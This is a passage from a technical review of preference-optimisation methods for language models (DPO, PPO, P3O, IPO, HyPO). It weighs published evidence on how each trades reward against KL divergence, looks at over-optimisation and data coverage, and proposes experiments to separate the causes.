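A few months before the P3O paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported the opposite ranking of DPO and PPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue reviews with positive sentiment. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and also to label the training pairs, always choosing the more positive continuation as the winner.

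"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO and simpler baselines across 22 training runs. DPO was run with four values of β (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5), and PPO with four target KL divergences (3, 6, 9 and 12 nats). The true reward and the KL divergence were measured every 100 steps until convergence. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence.

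PPO normally learns from a reward model, so errors in that model could explain a low true reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained PPO directly on the classifier's scores, using both a standard implementation and one with further tuning and normalised rewards. DPO still achieved a higher reward at the same KL divergence.

This result is evidence about how well PPO optimised its objective, not about the objective. With the true reward, the policy that maximises J lies on the true frontier, which no method can beat. DPO's curve lay above PPO's, so PPO must have fallen short of an attainable trade-off. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly found that PPO fell well below the theoretical limit on two other tasks.

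The two papers differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | Wu and colleagues, TL;DR and HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's training pairs | Fixed dataset | Fresh samples from the model |
| Reward on the plots | True reward | Proxy reward used in training |
| Model | GPT-2 Large | 1 and 6 billion parameters |
| Settings | Four values of β or target KL divergence | One main setting per method |
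| Tuning of PPO | Normalised rewards, further tuning | Learning rate chosen for PPO's best curve |
| DPO compared with PPO | More reward at every KL divergence | Higher reward, less KL-efficient |

The two papers differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the ranking. Their results don't strictly contradict each other, because offline and online DPO are different procedures. But they do rule out a general law that DPO trades reward against KL divergence less efficiently than PPO. In each paper, the newly proposed method came out best, so a replication by a third group would be stronger evidence than either result.

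Rafailov and colleagues also compared the two methods on TL;DR, with the same starting model that Wu and colleagues later used. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57% when each model always chose its most likely next token. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. These comparisons don't hold KL divergence equal, so they show that DPO could produce better summaries but not how much KL divergence it needed to do so.

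### How to read a reward-KL curve

Researchers produce these curves in two ways. Wu and colleagues plotted checkpoints from a single run, which shows how reward and KL change during training. Others train many models with different KL coefficients and plot only the final results. Checkpoints are the right data for testing Wu and colleagues' hypothesis because it concerns DPO's intermediate steps. A developer who only wants a good final model cares more about the endpoints, since a method could make a poor trade-off partway through training and still end with a good one.

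Rafailov and colleagues combined the two approaches by plotting checkpoints from several settings. Readers of such a plot tend to focus on the highest points, which are likely to be higher when more settings are tried. A fair comparison therefore requires a similar number of settings for each method.

Noise can also produce an apparent gap. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a method that learns the value of each possible next token, again on TL;DR and HH. It varies the KL coefficient, plots the final reward and KL divergence of each run, and smooths the results into curves. The curves differ in places, but the paper attributes most of the differences to noise. A plot with one run per method doesn't show how much two runs of the same method would differ, so readers could mistake noise for a real difference between methods.

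The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged, and the KL divergence in J describes the model at that temperature. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, so the model is effectively a different policy with a different KL divergence. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to those at temperature 0 in only 17% of cases. A win rate at temperature 0 therefore can't be matched with a KL divergence measured at temperature 1.

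### When more KL divergence makes responses worse

On the true frontier, reward never falls as KL divergence increases. With a proxy reward, response quality can fall even while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, then falls beyond some point. The 2026 paper adds that this turning point must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from.

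So a method that moves farther from the reference policy doesn't always produce better outputs, even if it gains a lot of reward per nat of KL. If DPO's HH checkpoint had passed the point where further divergence lowers quality, that would explain GPT-4's preference for P3O. But locating that point requires judging quality at many KL divergences, and this comparison covers only two checkpoints.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used offline DPO to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization dataset, with seven values of β for each size. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. In runs with a weak KL penalty, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the training data and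 then dropped while KL divergence kept growing.

They fitted the curves with a formula from the earlier work on reward models. Writing a and b for its two constants, to avoid confusion with β, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

When a and b are positive, this formula rises to a maximum at log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a curve with a peak more clearly than they support this exact formula.

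The study also tested IPO, a method like DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss targeting a fixed implicit margin. At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO and was less prone to over-optimisation. But β sets a different target in each loss, so a lower KL divergence at the same β can simply mean a more cautious setting. The decline in win rates is more informative. It was smaller for IPO, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or none.

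The 1-billion-parameter models also drifted farther from the reference model than the larger ones did at the same settings, and had lower win rates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tried penalising long responses, because DPO tends to exploit a preference for length. The penalty changed the trade-off but didn't prevent the decline, and at low KL divergences it made the results worse.

These runs show that DPO has the same over-optimisation problem as methods with a separate reward model. The training loss predicted the win rate poorly, so it is little help in detecting the problem. None of the runs used PPO, so they can't show that DPO controls KL divergence less well than a policy gradient.

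### The effect of fresh samples

The use of fresh samples might explain why Wu and colleagues got a worse result for DPO than Rafailov and colleagues had. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of sampling separately by using the same loss, IPO, for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the pairs changed.

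To measure quality, the researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters and treated its choices as the truth. They used it to relabel each dataset. The offline runs trained directly on these labels, while the online runs learned from a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, trained on the same labels. So neither method could learn from the golden model beyond the labelled pairs. The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed baseline.

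Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also reached a higher peak win rate. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

The design favoured offline training, whose curves pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while online training used one fixed setting. Online training still did better, so insufficient tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

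Tang and colleagues then saved the pairs that an online run had generated, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. Offline training on these same responses in a different order closed little of the gap, except on the chat dataset. The benefit apparently came from training on pairs close to the current policy at each stage, not just from seeing a wider range of responses.

Given these results, online sampling probably doesn't explain DPO's weaker results in the P3O paper. If fresh samples help DPO as they help IPO, online sampling should have improved DPO's trade-off between reward and KL. Tang and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to DPO, but they didn't test this or compare IPO with PPO.

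### Online DPO and policy gradients on later benchmarks

Lanchantin and colleagues brought the comparison closer to current practice in 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO. For maths, the reward was whether the answer was correct. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses. These are some of the results, in per cent for the maths tests and as each benchmark's own score for the other two:

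| Method | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4-1106 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed equally well on maths, within the reported errors. On general instructions, online DPO did clearly better on AlpacaEval and GRPO did better on Arena-Hard. Both methods did much better than offline DPO. Generating new responses only every few steps also worked. DPO with a new batch every 100 steps scored 58.9% on Math500.

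The advantage of fresh samples that Tang and colleagues measured with IPO also appeared with DPO, on a newer model and different tasks. The results give less support to the idea that DPO usually reaches a higher reward than a policy gradient, since neither online DPO nor GRPO was consistently ahead. GRPO also differs from the PPO that Wu and colleagues used, so equal results here don't show that DPO and PPO would have performed equally well in 2023.

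These benchmark scores measure the quality of the final responses, not how far the model moved to produce them, so two models with equal scores could have very different KL divergences. In the DPO runs where Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy, the loss measured drift only from a recent version of the model, so it didn't directly limit the total distance from the original one.

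They did measure entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. On maths, it fell sharply during online training with both DPO and GRPO, so both methods concentrated on a narrower range of responses. These results don't suggest that the narrowing is specific to DPO, though entropy alone doesn't determine the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Some comparisons find that policy-gradient methods clearly outperform offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others as evidence of a performance gap between offline DPO and online methods such as PPO. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO in a system that adjusts sound settings on request. With a low β, offline DPO often failed to keep to the required output format, whereas GRPO was penalised for every deviation during training.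 But these comparisons change both the loss and the source of the samples, so they can't show that DPO's loss causes the difference.

### How general is the pattern?

The best-supported part of the claim is that online DPO used more KL divergence than P3O to reach the same reward. Wu and colleagues found that it used about 25% more on TL;DR and about 22% more on HH. P3O is a policy-gradient method trained on pairs from the same kind of online sampling, so this comparison tests the effect of the weight in DPO's gradient more closely than any comparison with PPO. However, the evidence comes from one group using one implementation and one learning rate, which the group had chosen for PPO.

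The claim is much less certain when DPO is compared with PPO. DPO earned a higher reward on HH, but with a larger KL divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence requires plotting their curves together, which Wu and colleagues did only for TL;DR. The experiment on film reviews gave the opposite order for offline DPO. Ji and colleagues compared response quality and found PPO ahead of DPO on summarisation but behind it on dialogue. How well a developer implements and tunes PPO may matter more than the choice between the two losses.

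Later work has confirmed several related findings, including over-optimisation in DPO and the benefit of fresh samples. The specific pattern from 2023 remains unconfirmed because the later studies described above either omit one of the two methods or don't compare them at equal KL divergence.

A direct test would be to train online DPO and PPO from the same starting model with the same reward model, tuning each method's learning rate separately and repeating every run with several random seeds. Both methods would need to be run at a range of β values, so that they cover overlapping ranges of KL divergence. One could then compare their proxy rewards at equal KL divergence and have a judge that neither method was trained on assess the responses at those same points.

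## Why might online DPO spend more KL for the same reward?

The published experiments don't isolate why online DPO used about 25% more KL divergence than P3O at the same reward. The most likely causes are old training pairs and larger effective steps, both part of the training set-up rather than the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the loss, which they think moves the model toward the target policy without directly taking the reward into account. A calculation and a later experiment suggest that the loss alone adds only a few per cent to the KL divergence.

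### What online sampling changes

The first half of the hypothesis doesn't distinguish online DPO from policy-gradient methods, since the gradient of J also pulls the policy towards π*. The second half is only partly true of online DPO, since the reward still affects every update. With soft labels, it enters through σ(Δ_r), which levels off as the reward difference grows. With hard labels, it enters through the choice of winner.

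Wu and colleagues describe both hard and soft labels but don't say which they used in the experiments. Hard labels are noisier, especially when the two responses have similar rewards. At the first step, with a reward margin of 1, the average squared weight (leaving out β) is 0.25 with hard labels and 0.053 with soft ones. At a margin of 4, the values are 0.25 and 0.232. Random movement raises KL divergence without raising reward, so hard labels could explain part of the gap.

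Online sampling also largely removes the problem of missing coverage, because fresh pairs come from the policy itself.

In the comparison with P3O, both methods used the same starting model, reward model and learning rate, so the gap must come from something that differed between them, such as the pair weight, the clipping, the replay buffer or β, or from a shared setting that affected them differently.

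### How much can the bounded weight cost?

DPO's weight barely grows once the reward margin is large, so DPO may put too little effort into the most valuable improvements. One can estimate the cost of this for a small first step from the reference policy. Let u(y) be the change in the log-probability of response y. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(u),\qquad \text{gain in reward}\approx\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)$$

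If a method changes the log-probabilities in proportion to some v(y), scaling v to produce a gain G gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{G^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Cov}(v,r)^2}$$

Suppose there are three equally likely responses, each with its own logit. The policy gradient then changes each log-probability in proportion to r − r̄, which is the most efficient direction possible. Soft-label DPO changes it in proportion to the sum of σ(r − r′) − ½ over the other two responses, where r′ is the other response's reward. Dividing DPO's KL divergence by that of the policy gradient, for the same gain, gives

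$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Cov}(v,r)^2}$$

For rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the variance of v is 0.477, the variance of r is 2.889 and their covariance is 1.172. The product of the variances divided by the squared covariance is 1.003, so DPO needs about 0.3% more KL divergence than a policy-gradient update for the same reward.

| Rewards | Policy gradient (r − r̄) | DPO (v) | Extra KL divergence for DPO |
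|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 2.33, −0.67, −1.67 | 0.93, −0.22, −0.71 | 0.3% |
| 10, 1, 0 | 6.33, −2.67, −3.67 | 1.00, −0.27, −0.73 | 3% |
| 80, 5, 0 | 51.67, −23.33, −28.33 | 1.00, −0.01, −0.99 | 25% |

Only the proportions within each list matter. To reach the observed gap, as in the last row, people would have to prefer the best response to the second-best by odds of more than 10³² to one under the Bradley-Terry model.

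The result doesn't depend much on having only three responses. With very many equally likely responses and normally distributed rewards, the extra KL divergence is under 1% when the standard deviation is 1, and it approaches 4.7% as the standard deviation grows without limit. First-step saturation therefore adds far too little KL divergence to explain a 25% gap in these cases.

The toy case assumes that all responses are equally likely, and it leaves out the shared parameters and noisy samples of real training. Unequal probabilities also make the ordinary policy gradient less efficient, sometimes more so than DPO. Later in training, DPO's weight shrinks at different rates for different pairs, so its inefficiency could grow after the first step. But with soft labels and a separate logit for each response, the inefficiency is temporary, because DPO ends at the target policy, which is on the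 frontier.

### What the weights do in practice

In the learning-dynamics study by Wang and colleagues, the one-third of tokens with the largest absolute advantages in PPO had negative advantages on average. Removing these tokens from training lowered the model's win rate, but giving them less weight could improve it. This is some evidence that flattening the largest weights needn't hurt, although the result concerns tokens in PPO and measures response quality, not KL divergence.

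The study's results are also consistent with the idea that DPO moves the model toward a particular target. DPO's updates made the finished model's answers more likely throughout training, whereas PPO's updates had an effect close to zero, making them very slightly less likely. However, Wang and colleagues trained DPO offline, and a fixed dataset could alone explain this consistency. They also sampled checkpoints only every 1,000 steps for DPO and every 400 for PPO, and did not account for how the optimiser rescales gradients.

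They found that early in training, the half of the DPO update that raises the winner's probability did most to move the model towards its final answers. From about step 3,500, the half that lowers the loser's probability contributed more, and after about step 5,500 the winner's half moved the model away from those answers. They suggest this happens because probability taken from losers flows to other responses that are already likely under the model. Those responses needn't have high rewards, so late in training this could increase KL divergence without increasing reward, but they didn't test that.

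### The logistic and squared losses on language models

Gao and colleagues came close to testing the loss directly. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR with PPO, with REBEL's squared loss, and with a form of online DPO that they call Iterative DPO. The last uses the logistic loss and always labels the higher-reward response as the winner. All three methods learned from fresh responses with the same learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient. The results are averages over three seeds, with GPT-4 comparing each model's summaries with human ones:

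| Model | Method | Reward | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Iterative DPO | 1.73 | 29.7 | 47.2% |
| | PPO | 1.74 | 29.3 | 51.7% |
| | REBEL | 1.84 | 32.6 | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | Iterative DPO | 2.37 | 28.1 | 63.1% |
| | PPO | 2.37 | 27.2 | 67.4% |
| | REBEL | 2.44 | 29.0 | 70.2% |

At almost the same reward, Iterative DPO had 1.4% more KL divergence than PPO on the smaller model (0.4 nats) and 3.3% more on the larger one (0.9 nats). Runs of a single method varied by 0.5 to 0.6 nats.

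REBEL is a closer stand-in for P3O, because its weight also depends on the full reward margin. It reached a higher reward than Iterative DPO but also moved farther from the starting model. If the reward gain over the starting model grows with the square root of KL divergence, Iterative DPO would have reached rewards of 1.84 and 2.41 at REBEL's divergences, where REBEL reached 1.84 and 2.44. The two losses appear to give nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

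This is strong evidence that the logistic loss doesn't greatly increase the KL divergence needed for a given reward, but the setup differs from that of the P3O experiments. Iterative DPO puts the KL penalty into the reward and resets its reference policy in every round, which returns its implicit margins to zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how DPO's weight behaves far from a fixed reference. The scale settings of the two losses (β = 0.05 and η = 1) weren't matched either. GPT-4 also preferred PPO's summaries by more than 4 percentage points at equal reward and similar KL divergence, so the methods may differ in a way that reward and KL divergence don't measure.

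In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the REBEL and DPO losses on the same pairs, each containing the best and worst of five responses from the starting model. They set η to a million, which effectively keeps REBEL's weight proportional to the reward margin. REBEL scored 48.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 34.5 on Arena-Hard, while DPO scored 44.9 and 34.0. Knowing the size of the margin seems to help somewhat, but these scores don't show how it affects KL divergence.

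### Weak correction after an overshoot

DPO pulls the policy back only weakly on pairs with a clear winner. This does no harm until something pushes the policy too far, such as an oversized step, a run of hard labels in the same direction, or an update on other pairs that share the same parameters.

The HH results allow a partial check. DPO's best checkpoint gained 0.897 in reward at a KL divergence of 12.01 nats, so J was above its starting value only if β was below 0.075. With β = 0.1, J would have ended 0.30 below its starting value. Because J rises along the frontier from the reference policy to the target, that would mean the run went past its target or strayed from the frontier.

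Wu and colleagues don't report the β they used for DPO, so this is inconclusive. At a coefficient of 0.1, the best checkpoints of P3O and PPO would also fall below their starting J, by 0.09 and 0.12 respectively. All three methods would then have overshot, DPO the most.

Choosing the highest-reward checkpoints could also have inflated DPO's divergence on HH, since a method that converges sooner spends longer on the plateau where only KL divergence still grows. This can't easily explain the 25% gap on TL;DR, because there the curves were compared at the same reward.

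### Stale pairs

Wu and colleagues' online DPO draws its pairs from a replay buffer and, unlike PPO and P3O, doesn't correct for their age. If the buffer keeps every pair and training samples from it evenly, the average pair comes from about halfway through the run so far. Part of each DPO update is then based on responses that the policy now rarely produces. Because the network shares parameters across responses, those updates can also shift the policy's current responses without improving them.

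Newer data does improve the trade-off in other experiments. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) ran DPO in several rounds, adding fresh responses each time, and each round reached a higher reward at the same KL than the round before. Later rounds had also received more training, so the fresh data wasn't the only change. However, the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues with IPO also suggests that newer data helps.

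Training on slightly stale pairs seems harmless. In the maths runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, updating the model that generated the pairs only every 100 steps did not hurt performance. On general instructions, an interval of 10 steps lowered the AlpacaEval score from 83.1 to 81.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 62.8 to 61.1, both with GPT-4-1106 as judge. With GPT-4o as judge, the Arena-Hard score fell further, from 50.4 to 43.0. An interval of 100 steps was too unstable on this task, where 32 steps covered all the prompts. A buffer that spans a whole run would hold much staler pairs than most of these settings produced.

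Training on stale pairs is a leading possible explanation because the two sets of TL;DR results differ in this respect. Iterative DPO used fresh pairs and stayed close to PPO, while DPO with a replay buffer fell well behind P3O. Other settings differed too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Clipping and the KL coefficient

P3O limits each update by clipping, and DPO doesn't. Wu and colleagues trained P3O on HH with and without clipping, at learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 and 1e-5. Clipping improved the reward-KL curve, mostly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped more at higher learning rates, where a single step can change the policy more.

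Without clipping, P3O therefore behaved more like DPO did in the main experiments, with a higher final reward and weaker KL control. The lack of clipping is thus plausibly part of why online DPO uses more KL for the same reward. But P3O's weight grows with the reward margin, whereas DPO's is bounded. That bound already limits how much any one pair can affect the update, so DPO may need clipping less. Iterative DPO also lacked clipping and still came within a few per cent of PPO.

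They also varied P3O's KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.2. Larger values improved the reward-KL curve slightly but reduced the final reward by more, so they suggested that a smaller coefficient may be preferable. If their DPO runs used a lower β than their P3O runs, DPO should reach a higher reward on a slightly worse curve. That matches the direction of the result, but a slight change in the curve isn't enough to produce a 25% gap.

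### The borrowed learning rate and the size of the steps

Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and chose the one with the best reward-KL curve. They used the same rate for P3O and DPO without tuning it for either. They doubled PPO's batch size so that all three methods trained on the same number of responses, although P3O and DPO, which use pairs of responses, trained on half as many prompts as PPO. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues tried several settings for both DPO and PPO in their film-review experiment, where DPO performed better.

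A method isn't always at a disadvantage when it runs with settings chosen for another. P3O had the best trade-off between reward and KL at the learning rate chosen for PPO. The new method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* also ran with settings optimised for PPO, and its reward-KL curve was very similar to PPO's.

At small margins, DPO's gradient is about β/2 times the policy gradient, or a twentieth of it when β = 0.1. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, DPO should therefore have learned slowly. But it converged faster than P3O on TL;DR, which suggests that the optimiser rescaled the gradients.

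Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, ε. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor therefore barely changes the update, as long as ε is small relative to the gradient. So when DPO's weights shrink because the model has learned most pairs, the steps don't necessarily shrink with them. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, the step is 99% of the learning rate when ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 1% when ε = 10⁻⁴.

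Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that raising Adam's ε made it more stable. They used 10⁻⁴ for maths and 10⁻⁸ for general instructions. They suggest that when ε is very small, updates stay large even when the true gradient is near zero, so noise drives them. Adam affects policy gradients in the same way, so it would hurt DPO more only if DPO's gradients were noisier or shrank faster.

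Larger steps can worsen the trade-off even when they point in the right direction on average. Suppose each step combines steady progress with independent random noise, both proportional to the step size. Doubling the step size halves the number of steps needed for a given gain, but the noise in each step adds four times as much variance, so the total KL divergence from noise doubles. If noise accounted for a quarter of P3O's KL divergence and DPO's effective steps were twice as large, DPO would use 25% more KL divergence for the same reward.

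Those two figures are illustrative, since the paper doesn't report step sizes or noise. But this explanation accounts for both DPO's faster convergence and its higher KL divergence, so step size ranks alongside stale pairs as a possible cause. The lack of clipping would make the effect of step size worse.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The cleanest test would start from saved checkpoints of one training run. At each checkpoint, the model would generate a large batch of fresh response pairs, and researchers would use it to compute three updates with the same β: soft-label DPO, the squared loss on margins, and the pairwise policy gradient with the KL penalty. They would scale each update to produce the same KL divergence from the checkpoint, because equal learning rates can change the policy by different amounts. They would then measure how much each update changes the reward and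 the KL divergence from the reference policy on new prompts.

The squared loss and the policy gradient should gain the same reward for a given increase in KL divergence from the reference policy, since their expected updates differ only by a constant factor. Any difference between them would indicate an error or show how noisy the test is. If DPO gained less reward for the same increase in KL, the cause would be the weight in its gradient. Repeating the test early, midway and late in training would directly test the claim about DPO's intermediate steps.

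Researchers could then add hard labels, a replay buffer and the usual optimiser settings to full training runs one at a time, and compare runs with and without clipping. A KL gap that appeared only with the buffer would suggest that stale pairs were the cause, while one that shrank as the learning rate fell would suggest step size.

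## Does DPO limit the KL divergence when the dataset is fixed?

Offline DPO limits the KL divergence only indirectly. β determines how far the target policy lies from the reference policy, but the loss doesn't measure how far the model's own responses have drifted. If the dataset leaves out some kinds of response, or if one response wins every recorded comparison in its pair, the model can move much farther than β suggests. Short training runs often avoid the largest shifts, and several changes to the method make it more robust.

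### Responses missing from the dataset

Estimating the KL divergence requires samples from the model, and offline DPO draws none. Its loss depends only on probability ratios within the recorded pairs, so probability can move to other responses without changing the loss.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and labellers have only compared A with B. They prefer A 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1.1. Response C is worse than both, with a reward of −2 where B has 0, but no pair contains it. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever A is three times as likely as B:

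| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target | 74.9% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.562 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Half on C | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 0.562 | 1.34 | −0.59 |
| Mostly C | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | 0.562 | 3.21 | −1.72 |

The last three policies have the same loss, although two of them are far worse than the starting model. Changing the loss function applied to each pair doesn't help. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO, which uses a squared loss, and gives a similar example in which the data compare only two of three responses and infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

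The DPO loss permits this drift but doesn't always cause it. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, so C ends at 1.7%. In a neural network, an update on A and B also changes the probability of C, and no term in the loss corrects a change in the wrong direction. Training on fresh samples would reveal the drift. If C reached 50%, it would appear in half of the samples, and PPO would subtract 3.2β from its already low reward each time. Online DPO would compare C with A and B, and C would be the rejected response.

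### How much coverage does offline DPO need?

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this weakness in a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those a trained policy might produce. The theorem assumes that the data come from the reference policy and that DPO's implicit rewards are close to the true rewards on average over that policy's responses. The second assumption favors DPO, because comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the rewards of both responses. Even so, the theorem shows that J can be infinitely low.

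Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Suppose both of those implicit rewards are too low by a small amount δ, with the rewards shifted so that Z = 1. Each response then has its target probability multiplied by e^(−δ/β), and the probability that remains,

$$1-e^{-\delta/\beta},$$

goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. Because the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite.

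A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so its KL divergence stays finite. If the reference probability of the third response were one in a million, a policy probability of 9.5% for that response would contribute about 1.1 nats to the KL divergence, and 63% would contribute about 8.4. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, and training might not find such a policy.

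Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to rule such policies out. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The shortfall in J is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward. Taken literally, this condition makes the bound too loose to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability below 10⁻²²⁵. A policy could always choose that response, so C would have to exceed 10²²⁵. The guarantee is useful only if the model generalises from the responses in the data to similar ones.

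Online RLHF, which here means fitting a reward model to the fixed dataset and then optimising it with a method such as PPO, needs less. The probability ratios have to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The argument is short. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the regularised objective must do at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no KL penalty. Its gain in reward is at most 2R, so

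$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This is loose compared with the 7 nats of PPO's best HH checkpoint, and it applies to the exact maximiser, which a PPO run may not reach. Song and colleagues also point out that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still make individual responses enormously more likely. Their result therefore requires less of RLHF than of DPO, but what it requires can still be demanding.

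The difference arises because RLHF measures the KL divergence on the model's own samples, and because developers can clip or normalise the scores of an explicit reward model. DPO places neither limit on its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), outside the dataset. The usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent holds only if the implicit reward is right for every response, but supervised training can make it accurate only on average over responses like those in the dataset.

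### Adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples

Song and colleagues restore the missing check in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses. These responses need no labels or reward model, because the penalty uses only their probabilities under π and π_ref. However, the model has to generate text during training.

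They trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one pass through the preference data. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

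HyPO reduced the KL divergence by 40% on the smaller model and 29% on the larger one, and its reward was slightly higher. The gain in win rate on the smaller model is less certain, since the win rate varied by about 2.5 percentage points across seeds. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes, HyPO again drifted less than DPO. The table compares one setting of each method, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well.

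For general chat, they fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. Both raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0%, DPO to 28.4% and HyPO to 30.7%.

The TL;DR setup largely followed that of Gao and colleagues, so the results can be roughly compared with the online runs in the previous section. With 2.8 billion parameters, PPO and Iterative DPO both won more than 60% of comparisons at about 28 nats. Offline DPO did much worse at more than twice the divergence, although it uses the same logistic loss as Iterative DPO. The fixed dataset is therefore a more likely cause than the loss, although other training details also differed. HyPO closed only part of the gap. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore not fully explain why online RLHF works, and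 suggest that explicit reward models may generalise better.

### When one response always wins

Hard labels cause a separate problem that better coverage doesn't solve. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, the loss has no finite optimum, and training pushes the policy towards never producing B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this holds for any β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference implies an infinite reward margin, which no finite KL penalty can offset.

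Few real preferences are that clear, but they can look that way in small samples. If people prefer A 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three labels all favour A. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so one response in each pair wins every recorded comparison.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider the case where no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of the losing responses goes to zero, provided every winning response keeps some probability. The winners' total probability can be tiny, so nearly all the probability may go to responses that aren't in the data. They conclude that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss.

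The effect on speed can be large, as a calculation for one pair shows. If A and B have their own logits and A won, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\Delta_\pi+e^{\Delta_\pi}=1+2\beta^2 t,$$

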